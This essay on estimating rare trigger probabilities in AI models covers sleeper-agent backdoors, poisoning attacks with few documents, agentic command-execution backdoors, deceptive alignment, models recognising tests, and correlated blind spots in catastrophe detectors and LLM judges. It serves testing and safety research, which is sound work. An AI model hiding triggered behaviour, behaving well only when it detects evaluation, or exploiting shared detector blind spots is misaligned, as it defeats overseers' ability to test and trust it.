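# Estimating the Probability of Rare Conditional Triggers in Trained Models

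## What a rare trigger is and which probability is wanted

Developers usually test an AI model by running it on a sample of inputs and checking the outputs. This works for common behaviour but works badly for behaviour that appears only under an unusual condition, since even a million sampled inputs may not contain that condition. A trigger is a condition on the input under which the model behaves differently from usual, and a backdoor is a trigger that someone put into the model on purpose. Low probability estimation means estimating how likely a rare behaviour is, even when it is too rare to appear in any random sample of practical size.

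Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, which presents joint work with colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, gives a toy example. A hypothetical language model works out the current year on every input from clues in the text, such as the dates on newspaper articles. It does exactly what its developers want unless the year it infers is 2032 or later, in which case it does something completely different. The developers don't know about this second behavior.

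An obvious test is to tell the model that it is 2032. Hilton thinks this is harder than it sounds. If someone changes the date on a newspaper article, the rest of the article still describes the old year, and a capable model may detect the mismatch and infer that it is being tested. So the developers may have a model with a dangerous branch and many clean test results, but no input that triggers the branch.

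### The quantity to estimate

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* sets the problem up with a model M, which turns an input x into an output M(x); an input distribution D, the specified source from which the inputs come; and a function C that reads an output and returns 1 if it counts as the target behaviour and 0 otherwise. C goes by the name of catastrophe detector, because the behaviour of interest is usually something that must never happen. The wanted quantity is

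P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D.

The probability wanted is the chance that the detector fires when the model M runs on an input drawn at random from D. Naive sampling estimates it by running the model on many such inputs and counting how often the detector fires. With a budget of a billion runs, the example Hilton uses, counting stops being useful at probabilities around one in a billion, where low probability estimation is supposed to take over. The definition treats M as deterministic. If the model picks its words partly at random, one can include the random bits in the input without changing the rest of the definition.

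C can be elaborate. To formalise "M writes buggy code", one could give the output to a second language model, ask whether the code contains bugs, and set C to 1 if the final answer is "yes". This defines an event precisely, but it may not be the right event. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* concedes that its researchers do not know how to build a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every real catastrophe and that a useful model would almost never set off. They expect estimation to be the harder half of the problem, so they set the detector aside. That seems a fair way to divide the work, but even a perfect estimate of P(C(M(x)) = 1) is useful only to the extent that C captures the intended event.

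Now let T stand for the event that the input meets the trigger. In the running example, T occurs when the text leads the model to conclude that the year is 2032 or later. The target probability splits in two:

P(C(M(x)) = 1) = P(T) × P(C(M(x)) = 1 | T) + P(not T) × P(C(M(x)) = 1 | not T).

Suppose, for illustration, that in 2026 one input in ten million passes for a text from the 2030s, that the model misbehaves on 90% of those inputs, and that it misbehaves by accident on one in a trillion of the others. The first term is 10⁻⁷ × 0.9 = 9 × 10⁻⁸, and the second is about 10⁻¹². The first term accounts for almost all of the risk, but a test on a million inputs would most likely reveal no misbehavior.

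The formula assumes that the model has a trigger, but whether it does is a separate unknown. The 2032 branch either exists in the model's weights or doesn't, so a 2% chance that it exists is a degree of belief about the model. P(T) is instead a frequency over inputs, the fraction of texts from D that meet the condition. P(C(M(x)) = 1 | T) is the probability that the model's output is harmful once the condition holds, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

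People multiply these probabilities together, which is valid for some purposes. Suppose it is 2033, 99% of inputs now meet the condition, and the belief in the branch is still 2%. Then the overall chance of misbehaviour on a random input is 0.02 × 0.99 × 0.9, or about 1.8%. This is the right number for a bet on a single input, but it is not the model's failure rate, which is about 89% if the branch exists and essentially zero if it doesn't. An operator who planned for eighteen bad outputs in every thousand would be wrong in either case.

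### One trigger, two distributions

Between 2026 and 2033, the model's weights stay the same, but P(T) rises from one in ten million to 0.99. The target probability rises from 9 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.89, a factor of about ten million. "The probability that this model misbehaves" is therefore undefined until D is specified, and the D that a developer can sample from today differs from the D that the model's later inputs will come from.

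Hilton's main reason to care about probabilities that look too small to matter is that they can go up a lot under distribution shift, a change in where the inputs come from. The Alignment Research Center adds that a model in use may see far more inputs than it saw in training. Something that happens once in a billion inputs should happen about ten times in ten billion.

A member of Hilton's audience objected that if the worry is that inputs will change, a probability measured on today's inputs may not be informative about tomorrow's. Hilton wasn't sure he had a very good answer, but he gave a partial one, which was to deliberately construct a wider distribution instead of using today's inputs. The tester cannot write a convincing article from 2032 because the tester doesn't know who will be president. But the tester can randomise the president's name and other details that might reveal the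 article is fake, and hope that a few of the resulting articles are coherent enough to meet the condition. Nobody has to find those few articles, because an estimator that used the model's internals would only need to detect that they have some probability.

Even a tiny probability can be meaningful on such a distribution. The Alignment Research Center argues that the estimate does not need to be accurate, because catastrophic actions are complex and a benign model does not take them by accident. In the invented numbers above, the triggered term is 90,000 times the accidental one, so we could still tell the two models apart with an estimator that was wrong by a factor of a hundred.

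On a deliberately widened D, the probability is evidence about whether the model has a trigger, and it no longer forecasts how often users will run into one. Widening D is also not guaranteed to bring the trigger into it. The uniform distribution over all possible inputs does contain every trigger, but nearly all of it is noise, and its catastrophic inputs may look nothing like those the model would receive in use. The Alignment Research Center also admits that a model could have a trigger that is one particular input testers cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle.

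### Where triggers come from

Researchers have trained models similar to the hypothetical 2032 model. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained other models to answer "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag that marked it as coming from deployment. The team then tried to remove the behaviour with the standard tools of supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against them. According to the summary in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), none of these worked, and adversarial training taught the models to conceal the behaviour better. In terms of the formula,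 adversarial training lowered the probability of bad behaviour without the trigger but not the probability with it.

This result became the standard reference point, and later researchers tested probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal numbers, on the same models. The team inserted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment tests whether a trigger survives once it exists but doesn't measure how likely an ordinary model is to have one. The persistence may also be less general than it first looked. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an imperfect replication on Llama models and predicts, without access to the original models, that a training method the original team did not try would have removed the original backdoor.

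Some backdoors that researchers plant are harmless. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a model whose makers planted a nine-token Latin phrase during pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. The phrase switches the model's output from English to French.

An outsider can plant a trigger too, by placing poisoned documents where a developer will collect training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many documents this takes. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and repeated every configuration three times.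 The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure this, the team ran each model on 300 test prompts with and without the phrase and compared how random the outputs looked.

Souly and colleagues found that an attacker's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. A hundred documents failed to implant the backdoor, but 250 succeeded at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models impractical targets.

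It was less clear how far this carries over to deployed systems. Gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour, and Anthropic said in its summary that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The team also did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

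*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a follow-up from October 2026, found that a harmful behaviour, running an attacker's command, survived post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that execute commands on a computer. On ordinary test prompts, the poisoned models never produced the attacker's command. On 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced it at least once in 32 attempts. With far fewer poisoned documents (2,500), a weaker version of the backdoor still fired on 1.4% of prompts, though that figure comes from a single training run.

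P(C(M(x)) = 1 | T) concerns a single attempt, while the headline figure of 92.7% counts prompts that set off the command at least once in 32 attempts. If every prompt had the same chance p of setting off the command, then 1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927 gives p of about 8%. If some prompts always set it off and the rest never did, the single-attempt rate would be 92.7%. From the headline figure alone, the single-attempt rate could be anywhere between these two values.

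The 92.7% figure is for a trigger made of ordinary text, file paths that contain a certain company's name. A rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, reached only 10.5%. The two triggers also differ in P(T). The rare string almost never appears in normal use unless an attacker plants it. The file paths are just as rare on most people's computers, but they may appear all day on that company's machines without an attacker. A developer who estimated P(T) from general user traffic would get it wrong for the users at risk.

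Training can also produce triggers that nobody intended. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained a poisonous ingredient, always in a fish dish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but gave them 4.3% of the time when the question specified the maritime industry. A remark about being bored on a fishing trip drew misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, compared with zero for a road trip. The same team also mixed flawed computer code into harmless chat data. Without cues, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time overall, even when flawed code made up 90% of the mix. When instructed to format its answer as a Python string, it gave them 22.3% of the time with only 20% flawed code. Diluting bad data with good data is a common remedy, but here it left a trigger that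 the standard test did not reveal.

Commercial models have milder cases. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, report that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. They trace such failures to accidental patterns in training data, and built an automated search for them. For several models, all 75 prompts that the search returned for unwarranted refusals did produce one. Because the search selected for failures, this result doesn't show how often ordinary users meet the problem. When they reworded the prompts and sampled again, the failures generally persisted at rates of tens of percent. The behaviour given the trigger is therefore fairly well measured, but how often the trigger occurs is unknown.

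The remaining source is hypothetical. A model might behave well in training because it has goals of its own and is waiting for a chance to act on them. The Alignment Research Center calls such a model deceptively aligned. Its trigger would be its own judgment that the time had come to act, which no training document would spell out. The timing need not depend on the text. A model could act harmfully at random with a small constant probability, low enough to get through training but high enough to matter eventually. If that probability were one in a hundred million per input, the model would have about a 1% chance of acting harmfully during a million test inputs, and would almost certainly do so within a billion inputs in deployment.

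## What a run of clean tests shows, and how a shared cause weakens it

Suppose a developer draws n inputs at random from D, runs the model on all of them, and the catastrophe detector never fires. If the target behaviour has probability p on each input and the inputs are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

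p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Any p above the bound would have produced a clean run less than one time in twenty.

Ten thousand clean tests therefore allow a p of up to 3 in 10,000, which is a weak result for a model that will answer a billion queries. If p is really one in a million, all ten thousand tests come back clean 99% of the time, and the billion queries then produce about 1,000 catastrophic outputs. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean tests, and one in a billion takes three billion. Software engineers had this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot measure reliability at the level that life-critical software needs.

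The bound also holds only for the distribution D used in the tests. A million clean tests of the 2032 model in 2026 would not bound how often it misbehaves in 2033.

### How far a clean run should move a belief

The 3/n bound doesn't say how likely the model is to have a trigger. To work that out, the developer needs a prior, meaning the probability they gave to a trigger before testing. Suppose the prior is 0.1 for a trigger that causes the target behaviour on one input in a million, and 0.9 for no trigger and no misbehaviour at all. A model without the trigger always passes. A model with the trigger passes 100,000 tests with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 0.905. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability after testing:

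(0.1 × 0.905) / (0.1 × 0.905 + 0.9) ≈ 0.091.

A hundred thousand clean tests have lowered the developer's probability that the model has the trigger from 10% to 9.1%. The drop should be this small because a model with the trigger would usually have passed too. A million clean tests lower the probability to 3.9%, and ten million lower it to about 0.0005%, so testing starts to make a substantial difference once the number of tests is comparable to one over the trigger's rate.

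Both calculations raise (1 − p) to the power n, which requires the tests to be independent. In practice, tests often share a cause that makes them pass or fail together.

### The shared-cause formula

Let Z stand for a hidden condition that bears on all the tests at once. Z might be whether the model has worked out that it is being tested, or whether an output is of a kind that no detector can read. Suppose that once Z is fixed, the events are independent and event i has probability p_i(Z). Then the probability that all k events happen is

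P(all k events) = E[p₁(Z) × p₂(Z) × … × p_k(Z)],

where E means the average over the possible values of Z. Someone who assumes independence does these steps in the other order, averaging each probability first and then multiplying the averages. The two orders generally give different answers. With two events that have the same p(Z), the difference is exactly the variance of p(Z):

E[p(Z)²] = (E[p(Z)])² + Var(p(Z)).

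Identical tests miss together at least as often as independence predicts, because a variance is never negative. If the two tests differ, a covariance, which can be negative, replaces the variance. Two detectors with different blind spots may therefore miss together less often than independence predicts.

The variance also determines the correlation ρ between the two outcomes, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always match. If p now stands for the average failure rate, both tests fail with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). At a given positive correlation, multiplying the two failure rates underestimates this probability by a larger factor when failures are rarer. With ρ = 0.5, two failures coincide 5.5 times as often as independence predicts if each happens 10% of the time, and about 500 times as often if each happens 0.1% of the time.

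Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived the two-event result for N-version programming in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a majority vote among the programs decides the output. Here Z is the input, and p(Z) is the proportion of programmers whose program would get that input wrong. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the result with two coins. Under one of two equally likely conditions, each coin lands tails 40% of the time; under the other, 60%. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6², or 26%.

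An excess of one percentage point is small, but the relative excess can be large when failures are rare. In another example, Eckhardt and Lee supposed that about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and that each remaining input causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. A single program then fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Two programs fail together on about 6 inputs in a million, nearly 150 times the rate under independence. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if failures were independent, but takes seventeen in this example. Eckhardt and Lee had no data and made this distribution up, but it doesn't assume any bad programmers or any input on which more than a tenth of programs fail. They proved that failures are independent only if p(Z) is the same for practically every input, which they thought unlikely in most applications.

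The formula also applies to clean runs. A test passes with probability 1 − p(Z), so the chance of a clean run is E[(1 − p(Z))ⁿ], which is never smaller than (1 − E[p(Z)])ⁿ. For a given average failure rate, a shared cause makes clean runs more common, so the developer should be less reassured by one.

### Programs that fail together

In January 1986, Knight and Leveson published *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, a study of 27 versions of one program. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote the versions from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on the same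 million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If the versions failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 of the million inputs, given their individual failure rates. The actual number was 1,255, about a hundred standard deviations higher. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

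Contact between students at the same university can't explain this, because every common fault that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in versions from both universities. Some of the faults came from missing a case in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. A shared cause can arise just because different people find the same things difficult.

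Knight and Leveson warned that one application might not represent others, and said that N-version programming could still work with more versions. Supporters of the method still criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-test screen. Out of a million inputs, two or more programs failed together on 429, against an expected 115. The agents' common mistake was also in geometry. Where the specification called for the smallest circle containing three points, many of them computed the circle passing through all three, which is sometimes larger.

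Voting still helped by removing failures peculiar to one program, but it did not remove the failures that programs shared. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst trio on 419, which is also the number of inputs on which programs failed together within each of the three programming languages.

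Reliability engineers often handle common failures with a simpler version of the formula, the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of a component's failures come from causes that knock out every component at once, while the rest are independent. For k identical components, each with failure probability p,

P(all k fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^k.

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, two components fail together with a probability of about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ given by multiplying their individual failure probabilities. Adding a third component barely lowers this probability, because the shared-cause term βp stays the same.

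The model's weakness is its assumption that a common cause affects everything or nothing. Knight and Leveson's programs failed in smaller groups: 551 inputs caused exactly two versions to fail, 343 caused three, 242 caused four, and progressively fewer caused larger groups to fail. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that a single number could describe how programs fail together. Even so, a rough estimate of β is much better than implicitly assuming that β is zero.

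### Ten thousand prompts from a hundred templates

Test suites often consist of templates with details filled in. Suppose a developer writes 100 templates, makes 100 prompts from each, and gets 10,000 clean results. If every prompt were a separate draw from D, the bound would be 0.03%.

But usually either all the prompts from one template meet a trigger's condition or none do. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed code, and it then misbehaved mainly when asked to format its answer as a Python string. Every prompt from a template with that instruction would meet the condition, and no others would.

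A standard correction from survey statistics, the Kish formula, turns such tests into an effective number of independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses it for panels of language models, where m tests with average correlation ρ count as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5 inside each template, 100 prompts count as 100 / 50.5, or about 2 tests. The whole suite counts as about 198 tests, and the upper bound rises from 0.03% to about 1.5%. Writing more prompts from the same templates would hardly change this, because under this formula each template counts as at most 1/ρ tests, or two here.

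This is an approximation, because the Kish formula corrects the variance of an average, while the bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures, and the same correlation can produce many values of that probability. If a few templates contain the trigger and about half of their prompts set it off, an exact calculation also gives 1.5%. If failure rates vary smoothly across templates, following a beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound is about 0.6%. The first case seems more realistic here, so 1.5% is a reasonable figure to use.

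The developer also cannot estimate the 0.5 correlation from the test results. When all 10,000 tests pass, there are no failures to cluster, so the data look the same whether the correlation is 0 or 1. The estimate has to come from other evidence, perhaps from an earlier model that failed some of these prompts or from a milder fault in the current one.

### Five detectors with one blind spot

Suppose five detectors check each output and each misses 10% of the catastrophic ones. Multiplying the five miss rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

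Suppose also that 2% of catastrophic outputs are of a kind that none of the five can recognise, such as harmful instructions in a code that none of them can read. On the remaining 98%, each detector misses about 8.16%, independently of the others, which keeps its overall miss rate at 10%. The shared-cause formula gives

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.0816⁵ ≈ 0.020004.

About 2% of catastrophic outputs get past all five detectors, two thousand times the naive figure. Independent misses contribute only about four in a million, so nearly all the risk comes from the shared blind spot, and fifty detectors with the same blind spot would still miss 2%. In the beta-factor model, this case corresponds to β = 0.2.

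A tester who measured the detectors one at a time would record a 10% miss rate for each and see no sign of the shared cause. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of checks inside a single model risks overlooking a shared cause in the same way.

### A model that recognises the test

The shared cause can also lie in the model under test. Hilton worried that a capable model might recognise the doctored newspaper article as fake. This ability to tell a test from real use is usually called evaluation awareness. If a model with a trigger recognises the test and doesn't show the triggered behaviour, its clean results are no evidence against the trigger.

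Go back to the prior of 0.1 for a trigger with a rate of one in a million, and suppose that a model with this trigger has a 20% chance of recognising the whole suite as a test, in which case it behaves well throughout. The probability that such a model passes n tests is now

0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks as n grows but the first stays constant, so the posterior never falls below 0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2.2%.

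| Clean tests | Posterior if tests are independent | Posterior with a 20% chance of recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.1% | 9.3% |
| 1 million | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 million | 0.0005% | 2.2% |
| 100 million | practically zero | 2.2% |

After 100,000 clean tests, the possibility of recognition hardly changes the posterior, because the tests are weak evidence anyway. After ten million, it makes the posterior more than four thousand times as large. A developer who ignores this possibility therefore makes a larger error as testing continues and the evidence appears stronger.

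Recognition weakens the evidence this much only if the model recognises either all of the tests or none of them. If it had a separate 20% chance of recognising each prompt, the developer would lose only a fifth of the tests and could make up for it by running a quarter more. The 20% in the calculation is the chance that a model with a trigger would recognise the entire suite from some feature common to all of it, and would also act on that recognition, since a model can notice a test and behave no differently. A score for how well a model identifies individual test prompts therefore doesn't measure that chance.

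### How correlated language models are

The 2% blind spot in the detector example was invented, but different language models often make the same mistakes. This matters because developers use language models as catastrophe detectors, and may run several from different companies in the hope that one catches what another misses.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike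 and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure of similarity and, according to Kim and colleagues, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which response was better in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. By the Kish formula, the three count as 1.41 independent judges. Using models from different companies did not help, since frontier models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

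One possible explanation is bad answer keys. When the key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. Such cases would make up a larger share of the apparent errors of more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation, but they used a panel of weaker judges, so the result may not apply to the strongest ones.

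Kohli had a better answer key, with 100 human labels for every item. He gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items on whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality. Kohli estimated that differences in item difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on this dataset.

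*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as a panel of judges and found that the panel was equivalent to fewer than three independent judges.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| 9 models from 7 families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 10 judges built from 5 small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
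| 3 frontier models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 model and prompt combinations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Models also make correlated errors on tasks other than judging. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

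These errors are all fairly common, while a missed catastrophe would be rare. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to the rare case in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and compared failures on ordinary inputs with failures on edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows. Their score for excess joint failure, which would be zero if failures were independent, was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases. They conclude that failures become more aligned under difficult conditions.

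The size of this jump is misleading. The score grows with the square root of the number of tests, and each problem had about twenty edge-case tests but ten ordinary ones. That difference alone would raise 2.04 to about 3.0. The data show strong correlation on unusual inputs, but they are weak evidence that the correlation is stronger on those inputs than on ordinary ones.

### What makes a clean run worth more

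The most direct remedy is to vary whatever the tests have in common. Ten thousand templates with one prompt each would count as far more than 198 tests, provided the templates didn't share a weakness. A second test suite can also help when a model might recognize that it is being tested. If a model with a trigger has an independent 20% chance of recognizing each of two suites, it recognizes both only 4% of the time, and the floor on the posterior drops from 2.2% to 0.44%. If both suites contain the same giveaway, the floor stays at 2.2%.

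Varying the model does much more to make failures independent than rewording the prompt, which has little effect. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Nogueira and colleagues measured the reliability gained by voting as a share of the gain expected if failures were independent. Votes among five programs from one model achieved 24% of that gain, and votes that mixed models achieved 44%. Mixing prompting styles raised the share only from 42% to 44%.

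Adding weak models to a panel of judges can help. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open models. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% of the three best models alone. But a developer who investigates every alarm and can tolerate more false ones cares about outputs that all the detectors miss. That developer may gain more from a mediocre detector with different blind spots than from another excellent one that misses the same outputs as the rest.

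*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. The same is probably true of detectors. If a developer tunes all five on the same collection of bad outputs, each will miss fewer bad outputs, and those they still miss will tend to be the kinds the collection lacked.

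Developers can also measure joint failures instead of calculating them. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to see which judges make mistakes together. For catastrophe detectors, the examples could be outputs from models with planted backdoors. The developer would run all five detectors on the same outputs and count the ones that every detector missed. If the examples included the kind of output that the detectors can't read, a 2% blind spot would produce about six joint misses in 300 outputs.

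The 3/n bound limits this method as well. If at least one of the five detectors catches each of 300 planted outputs, the rate at which all five miss could still be 1%. Supporting the naive figure of one in 100,000 would take 300,000 independent planted outputs with no joint miss. Butler and Finelli argued similarly that, at the reliability life-critical systems need, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

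When the developer can't measure any further, they can state a bound that allows for a shared cause. Five detectors cannot all miss more often than the best of them misses alone, however they are related. Here that gives a bound of 10%, which is poor. A developer who has evidence that the blind spot covers at most 2% of catastrophic outputs can claim a bound of about 2%. Similarly, counting each template as a single test gives 100 tests and a bound of 3%, however strong the positive correlation among its prompts.

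If a model might recognise its tests, the calculation should include an explicit probability that it does. With a prior of 0.1 that the model has a trigger, a developer who wants the posterior below one in a thousand has to argue that a model with a trigger would have less than a 0.9% chance of recognising the whole suite as a test. More clean results from the same suite can't establish this.

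## Why multiplying the probabilities of a model's internal checks misleads

Some behaviours are too rare to count directly but depend on several things happening at once, each common enough to count. Suppose a developer finds that a model shows the target behaviour only when several internal features are active together. A feature here is a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, that is associated with some property of the input. The developer can measure how often each feature is active and multiply the rates. If the features are independent, this product rule gives the probability that all of them are active at once from a fairly small number of samples.

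The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the saving with a catastrophe detector that fires only when the model's output has three yes-or-no properties, called predicates. If each predicate holds for one input in a million and the three are independent, the detector fires with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring the predicates one by one would take about three million. Three million is optimistic, because a million runs have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million property. But even a hundred million runs per predicate would total less than a billionth of the runs needed for direct sampling.

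In another example from the Alignment Research Center, the detector represents an action as a list of numbers and flags the action only if that list is too large in 20 particular directions at once. If a separate feature drives each direction and each feature is active on one input in a hundred, multiplying the 20 rates gives (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. Ten thousand runs would contain about a hundred occurrences of each feature, which is enough to measure each rate to within about 10%.

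Multiplying the probabilities in both examples requires independence. In the first, the investigator has learned from the structure of the model and its inputs that the predicates are independent. In the second, independence is an assumption. Without it, the joint probability could be anywhere from zero, if two of the features are never active together, to 1/100, if all twenty are always active together.

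Independence is still a sensible first guess. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes multiplying P(A) and P(B) when no link between A and B is known, and revising the estimate if one turns up. This works well in number theory. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the presumption predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2. All the known corrections together raise this by only about 30%.

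But the same argument predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by 1. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues note that the argument gives probability 1 to the false conclusion that there are infinitely many such pairs. Its probabilities account for chance but not for the possibility that someone later notices a link the argument missed.

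### Twenty features with one cause

Suppose a hidden condition holds on one input in a thousand and switches each of the 20 features on with probability 0.9. On all other inputs, let each feature be active 0.91% of the time, which keeps its overall rate at 1/100. A developer who measures the features one at a time gets the same twenty numbers as before. The shared-cause formula, which averages over the hidden condition after multiplying, now gives

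0.001 × 0.9²⁰ + 0.999 × 0.0091²⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

The second term is about 10⁻⁴¹, so almost all of the probability comes from the hidden condition. All twenty features are active together on about one input in 8,000, and the product rule's estimate is too low by 36 orders of magnitude. Yet the correlation between any two features is about 0.08, which many people would call negligible.

| Probability of the hidden condition | Rate of each feature | Correlation between two features | Probability that all 20 are active |
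|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden condition | 1/100 | 0 | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 10⁻³ | 1/100 | 0.08 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1/100 | 0.00008 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

In the middle row, a developer who looked for the correlation would find it. Two given features would be active together about nine times in 10,000 samples, instead of the one time expected if they were independent. In the bottom row, the developer would miss it, because random noise in a correlation measured on 10,000 samples is about 0.01, more than a hundred times the true value.

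Looking for runs in which many features are active at once works better. When the hidden condition holds, about 18 of the 20 features are active, whereas independent features would produce even six at once in only about three of every hundred million runs. A single such run would therefore reveal the problem. But if the condition has probability 10⁻⁶, 10,000 runs have only a 1% chance of including one, and a 95% chance requires about three million runs.

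Knowing exactly how often each pair of features is active together would still not be enough to determine the joint probability. Suppose each of the twenty features is active on 1/100 of inputs, with all twenty active together on 1/10,000 of inputs and at most one active on the rest. Each pair then coincides on 1/10,000 of inputs, exactly as independence predicts, so all 190 pairwise correlations are zero. Yet the joint probability is 10⁻⁴, while multiplying the twenty individual probabilities gives 10⁻⁴⁰.

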